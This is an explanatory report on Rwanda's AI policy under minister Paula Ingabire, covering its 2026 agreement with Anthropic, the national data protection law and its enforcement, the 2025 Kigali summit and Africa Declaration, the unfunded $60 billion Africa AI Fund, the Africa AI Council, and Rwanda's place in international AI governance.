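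In February 2026, the government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic described it as the company's first formal agreement with an African government to cover several sectors. The company will support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths, and will give government developers access to Claude and the coding tool Claude Code, along with training and usage credits. The agreement also incorporates a 2025 education deal that provides 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for students in eight African countries.

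Ingabire wants foreign partners to train Rwandans and develop products with them. In September 2026, she added that African institutions should be able to "maintain, evaluate and sustain" the systems partners help to build. The agreement partly meets the first condition. Developers who learn to build public services with Claude gain skills they could also use with another company's model. MINICT's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health* also promises "strong country ownership".

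The announcements offer much less on the other conditions, and do not specify how many developers Anthropic will train, who will own the resulting software or who will pay for Claude when the credits run out. Rwandans may learn to maintain the applications, but Anthropic will still control the model inside them. The government could reduce this dependence by designing each service so that its model can be replaced, and by keeping its own Kinyarwanda test questions to compare models. The health questions show that Rwandan researchers can produce such tests.

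### What the data protection law requires

An AI service that records a patient's symptoms or a farmer's voice handles personal data, so it falls under Law No. 058/2021. The law took effect in October 2021, with a transition period of up to two years. It also covers organisations abroad that process the data of people in Rwanda, according to Data Protection Africa.

People can ask to see, correct, erase or move their data, and they can object to its use, complain to the regulator or go to court, according to The New Times' *Toughen your data protection parameters in an era where data is power*. An organisation needs their clear consent unless another legal ground applies, such as a contract, a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. A parent or guardian must consent for a child under 16, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Rwanda*. The public-interest ground matters for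 government AI because it can let a ministry use people's data without their consent.

Organisations that hold personal data must register with NCSA, and they must store the data in Rwanda unless NCSA authorises storage abroad. According to PwC's *Data protection in Rwanda*, the authorisation names each approved platform, and a company that changes its cloud provider may need a new authorisation. The text reproduced in Arxia's *Sharing, transfer, storage and retention of personal data* also allows NCSA to prohibit or suspend transfers out of the country.

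These rules give Rwanda leverage over foreign AI suppliers. A clinic needs permission from NCSA to store patients' records with an AI service on servers abroad, and NCSA could refuse. The rules also burden Rwandan start-ups, which often rent computing power abroad because little is available at home. Keeping data in Rwanda does not protect people from its misuse by Rwandan institutions.

Some of the provisions on transferring data abroad do not apply to public bodies carrying out their functions. This may restrict public bodies rather than favour them, since a similar clause in the European Union's data protection regulation prevents public authorities from using certain justifications for sending data abroad. At least some state bodies do take part in the system, as the trade ministry (MINICOM) says that it and four of its agencies have registered with NCSA.

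### Who enforces the law?

NCSA opened its data protection office in March 2022 to register organisations and investigate complaints, according to DataGuidance's *NCSA officially launches its data protection office* (2022). Rwanda was one of the few African countries to pass a data protection law without creating a separate authority for it, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *Key features of the new Rwandan data protection law*. NCSA works mainly on cybersecurity, in close cooperation with MINICT. It might handle a complaint against a private company well but find it awkward to investigate a ministry or a security service.

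The maximum administrative fine is Rwf5 million (about $3,400) or 1 per cent of global annual turnover, according to allAfrica's *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors*. PwC's *Legal and regulatory alert* says unlawful use of sensitive data can also bring up to ten years in prison. No fine appears to be on public record so far. That could mean NCSA prefers to correct problems quietly, or that it rarely acts. Regularly publishing complaints and their outcomes would help show which is true.

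The government is also trying to make its own data easier to use. According to IAPP's *Rwanda charts a new course for government data sharing*, the National Data Sharing Policy has a dedicated budget and a plan for 2025 to 2029 that begins with setting up a data governance unit and common standards. Shared data would help AI developers, but it would also let officials combine records that separate agencies now hold, which makes an independent regulator more important.

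### Outside assessments

In April 2026, UNDP's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* praised the country's connectivity and institutions but found weaknesses in most of the areas the AI policy was meant to strengthen. Data remained fragmented, the powerful chips that AI needs were scarce, and start-ups depended on expensive foreign cloud services. Many local investors did not understand AI companies or how long they take to develop a product. UNDP runs a start-up programme in Kigali and has no obvious interest in exaggerating these problems.

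Developers make similar complaints. Jean Marc Ntirushwa, whose company converts handwritten Kinyarwanda into digital text, said in August 2026 that institutions often refuse him documents because they are confidential. Some refusals may be justified, and clear sharing rules would help both sides identify them. Mabuka added that a good engineer can earn as much in a month working remotely for a Berlin company as a local contract pays in a quarter. Esther Kunda, a director general at MINICT, replied that the agency would provide shared computing power and connect start-ups with public-sector projects, which addresses the cost of computing but not the gap in pay.

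Concerns about civil liberties in Rwanda extend beyond AI. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the country 21 points out of 100 in 2021. In *Rwanda data protection bill must incorporate free speech safeguards* (2021), written while the bill was before parliament, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 welcomed the right of access to one's own data but objected that the bill had no provisions on journalism. Neither assessment shows that the government uses AI to monitor its critics, and the farming and health projects are not surveillance tools. But people who distrust the state may be less willing to describe their symptoms to an app that records them, and they have reason to want a regulator that can investigate the government as readily as a company.

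## What part have Ingabire and Rwanda played in African and international AI governance?

Rwanda has been most effective as a convener. It hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025, where 52 countries signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, and President Kagame now co-chairs a United Nations-backed commission on AI. Practical results are modest so far. By December 2026, nobody appeared to have put money into the $60 billion fund promised in Kigali. The Africa AI Council, which includes Ingabire, had met but did not seem to have published any recommendations.

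### The African Union and Smart Africa

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy aims to maximise AI's benefits, build African capabilities, reduce risks, and encourage investment and cooperation, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It focuses on agriculture, health care, education and climate adaptation.

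The strategy is a policy document and creates no legal duties for member states. The AU makes binding rules through treaties, such as its convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, and these apply only to the states that ratify them. Rwanda's National AI Policy is 15 months older than the strategy, so the ministry could align the two only by revising the policy.

Smart Africa, the alliance that Ingabire helped set up, is a looser body than the AU and gives companies a formal place. Its board consists of 42 heads of state, an AU commissioner, the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies), and representatives of business and development partners, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The alliance can broker projects and agreements but cannot make law. Kagame chairs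 the board, which gives Rwanda more influence there than it has as one of the AU's 55 members.

### The Kigali summit

C4IR Rwanda and MINICT organised the Global AI Summit on Africa, held on 3 and 4 April 2025, with the World Economic Forum. The theme was AI and Africa's "demographic dividend", the economic gain a country can make when a large share of its people are of working age. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) counts more than 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities, including over 1,000 from abroad. Ochieng's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (2025) gives a total of more than 1,000, which may be an early estimate or a count of foreign visitors alone.

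The Gates Foundation supported the launch of the Declaration, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025). The Mastercard Foundation partnered on a session for young people. The government also used the event to promote Rwanda abroad. Two days after it ended, Yorktown Solutions, a firm working for the Rwanda Development Board, filed a copy of the organisers' web page with the US Department of Justice as material it was distributing.

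According to the programme, Ingabire was to discuss Africa's opportunities in AI with Nigeria's digital minister, Bosun Tijani, and the head of the African free-trade area's secretariat. She was then to open the leaders' session, with Kagame, President Faure Gnassingbé of Togo and the chair of the AU Commission. allAfrica quoted her as saying that Rwanda had created regulatory sandboxes "to test and learn" while it deployed AI.

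At the summit, which Rwanda hosted, Ingabire also signed an agreement with Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation to create the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. The foundation pledged $7.5 million, and the deal was probably the most concrete of the summit.

Crystal Rugege, the head of C4IR Rwanda, unveiled the Declaration. A week earlier, Ingabire had announced an AI Maturity Index to measure how ready Rwanda and its public institutions were for AI, The New Times reported. She wanted to develop the index, a tool from Rwanda's national policy, with other African countries through the AU and Smart Africa.

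### What the Africa Declaration commits governments to

Smart Africa, C4IR Rwanda and the Kenyan technology company Qhala coordinated the Declaration. The full text has seven groups of commitments (AI Expo Africa, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

| Area | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Talent | AI teaching at every level of education, stronger doctoral programmes, public AI literacy, and an African AI Scientific Panel to study risks and opportunities |
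| Data | A framework for open African datasets and AI models, with common standards for security and privacy |
| Computing | Regional data centres on a fast continental network, with affordable access for researchers and start-ups |
| Markets | Regional hubs for AI companies, "Africa-first" procurement and shared regulatory sandboxes |
| Investment | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and philanthropic sources |
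| Governance | National policies aligned with the Continental AI Strategy, a platform for sharing good practice, and rules for moving data across borders |
| Cooperation | Support for the Africa AI Council |

The Declaration is best understood as a political promise, though its wording somewhat resembles a treaty's. The signatories describe themselves as "duly authorized", and many of the promises begin with "We shall". But the text has no ratification procedure, no deadlines or national contributions, and no penalty for a government that does nothing. Rugege said she hoped participants would report progress when they next met, but the text does not require them to.

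Two of the commitments are in tension with Rwanda's own practice. Ten months after committing to "Africa-first" procurement, the government made its agreement with Anthropic, an American company. This may not be a breach, because the text does not define the term and few African companies offer a comparable model. Rwanda also promised to help data move across African borders, but its data protection law restricts storing personal data abroad. The Declaration allows for national data protection laws, so Rwanda can keep this rule, but regional data centres would be much less useful if every signatory had a similar one.

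The signatories call for safeguards to prevent harm and protect privacy, rights and the environment. They do not name any use of AI that governments should prohibit.

### Who signed

The published list has 54 signatories, including 52 countries, the AU and Smart Africa. NUS Centre for International Law's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025) gives the same breakdown. Reports of 52 and 54 are both correct, because only the higher figure includes the two organisations.

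Matata wrongly says in *Africa's journey toward ethical AI adoption* that all 55 AU member states endorsed the Declaration. The AU signed as an organisation, which does not make each member a signatory. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic are not on the list of signatories, although News Ghana names Congo as one. Rwanda's relations with Congo had collapsed by then over the M23 rebellion in eastern Congo, which probably explains Congo's absence. Tanzania's absence is harder to explain, since the organisers listed its education minister among the summit's leading participants.

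### The $60 billion fund

The Declaration says that the Africa AI Fund "will be established", but when Rugege presented it she spoke only of "ambitions to raise" the money. The $60 billion is a target. No government, company or donor appears to have publicly pledged a specific sum, and there is no sign that anyone has paid into the fund. The Gates Foundation's $7.5 million was for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, not the fund.

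In May 2025, a Senegalese official said there would be nothing concrete before the next AU summit because the fund's governance was unclear, according to News Ghana. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful and saw the fund's cost estimate as a sign of serious intent. By January 2026 the fund was still "largely on paper". The Declaration does not say how much governments, development banks and private investors should each contribute, and many governments have little to spare. African public debt averaged 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

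In February 2026, the African Development Bank and UNDP launched a separate effort, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi. According to UNDP (2026), they want to bring together $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. The announcement does not mention the Kigali fund. As with that fund, this is mostly money that the organisers hope to attract, but they have a timetable and a method for preparing projects.

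In November, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). These alternatives suggest that investors don't see the Kigali fund as the obvious place for their money.

### The Africa AI Council

The Council has made more progress than the fund, though it started late. Smart Africa launched it in Rabat in early 2025 and planned to present its 15 members at the Kigali summit, according to Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025). ENA's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa's AI Council* (2025) reported that the summit had launched the Council, but it still had no members. Smart Africa announced the members in November 2025, after more than 400 people applied.

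Ingabire is one of seven ministers on the Council, along with those of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight independent members include Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria. Four others work for Google, Microsoft, Orange and the Gates Foundation. The three companies have expertise the Council needs, but they sell services to the governments it will advise. This is a particular problem for Ingabire, who wants Africa to depend less on foreign suppliers.

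The Council's job is to make recommendations. News Ghana says it is meant to oversee the Africa AI Fund, but the Declaration gives it no such power. It held its first meeting on 24 January 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026), and first met in person in Barcelona around the start of March, during a telecoms trade fair. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but no specific decision.

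On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched another body, the AI Leaders Collective. Its purpose is to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The Council was already meant largely for the same purpose.

### Is AI oversold as a remedy?

Chinasa Okolo, an AI governance researcher who was on the summit's programme, argued afterwards in *AI Is Not Africa's Savior* (2025) that AI was being oversold as an answer to Africa's development problems. She warned against "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix problems whose causes are mainly economic or political. But she also wrote that many observers saw the summit as the first major international forum to represent African perspectives comprehensively.

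The organisers' own figures partly support her. In their programme, they said AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. Later in 2025, the African Development Bank projected a gain of up to $1 trillion by 2035, about a third as much over twice the time. The two forecasts may measure different things, but such a wide gap is a good reason not to base a budget on the higher one.

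Gomera (2025) writes in *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* that a mid-sized data centre uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes, and that money spent on training AI engineers could instead pay for schools or health workers. Gomera, who works for UNDP, still supports investment in AI, but only for serious problems such as food security and disease outbreaks.

Kagame and Ingabire accept part of this argument. Kagame told the summit that Africa should "build a strong foundation for connectivity" and called for infrastructure and training. Ingabire similarly stresses devices and digital skills, and starts from a public problem.

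Kagame wants the foundations so that Africa can compete in AI, and he told the summit that, despite doubts about privacy and safety, there was no way around using the technology. A sceptic would ask whether the money should go to AI at all. Both could support spending on electricity, internet access and good schools, which are worth having even if AI disappoints. Specialised chips and large data centres are a riskier investment, particularly when about 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity. The Declaration includes both kinds of spending without saying which should come first.

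### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African countries to sign the Bletchley Park declaration in 2023. Ingabire later attended the summits in Paris and New Delhi. The Africa Declaration refers to the "foundational outcomes" of the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, so many governments that had no part in the Bletchley Park summit have now at least acknowledged its results.

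In New Delhi in February 2026, Ingabire outlined her idea for a global compact on AI with two layers. The first would be a set of shared standards that are "non-negotiables for everyone" who builds or deploys AI. In the second, each country would adapt these standards to its own culture, languages and problems, according to Digital Watch. For example, a compact might require developers to test a medical system before patients use it, and Rwanda could specify that the tests must be in Kinyarwanda and cover malaria.

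The proposal fits Rwanda's interests. A small country has little power over companies in California or Beijing, and a common minimum would give it protection it could not negotiate alone. But the proposal is in some tension with Ingabire's preference for adaptive regulation at home, because nearly 200 countries would have to agree on any standard in advance, and one they could all accept would have to be fairly abstract. She also did not say what the non-negotiable standards should be or who would enforce them, the questions on which governments are most likely to disagree.

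At the end of the panel, the moderator, Rudra Chaudhuri, said he would love to see the summit in Kigali and asked what should happen before the next one, in Switzerland. Ingabire said the summits had moved from safety and governance towards impact and implementation, and she wanted future ones to measure that impact. She also suggested inviting communities that AI had affected, for better or worse. This is a good idea, and Rwanda could try it at home first, since its policy has no indicator for people harmed by AI.

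Ingabire said that the summit should come to Africa "sooner rather than later" and that Rwanda would be happy to host it. Rwanda could host it after Switzerland's turn at the earliest.

### The United Nations and regional diplomacy

In July 2026, the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Kagame and Marc Benioff, head of the American software company Salesforce. It has forty members from government, business and international organisations, according to Munga's *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026). At the launch in Geneva, Kagame said the commission's success would depend on cooperation between the public and private sectors, allAfrica reported. At the first meeting, members called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, according to the ITU (2026).

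The commission is modelled on an older UN commission on broadband, which tracks progress, influences policy and encourages investment, according to ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*. The AI commission is meant to complement the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss the subject directly. The Dialogue first met in Geneva that week and will reconvene in New York in May 2027. Kagame's position gives Rwanda visibility and access to investors, but governments, not the commission, would have to negotiate the kind of compact Ingabire described.

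Ingabire has also looked for allies within Africa. On 29 June 2026, she met Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, in Cairo to discuss joint AI pilots and common African positions in international forums, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda, Egypt Move to Strengthen Ai, Digital Tech Partnership* (2026). They agreed to work towards a memorandum of understanding.

Ministers of the East African Community had a draft regional AI strategy to consider in November, Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*. A regional agreement may be easier to reach than a continental one because fewer governments are involved and they already share a market. It could also settle the practical questions that the Africa Declaration leaves open, such as when a Rwandan clinic may store its records in Kenya.
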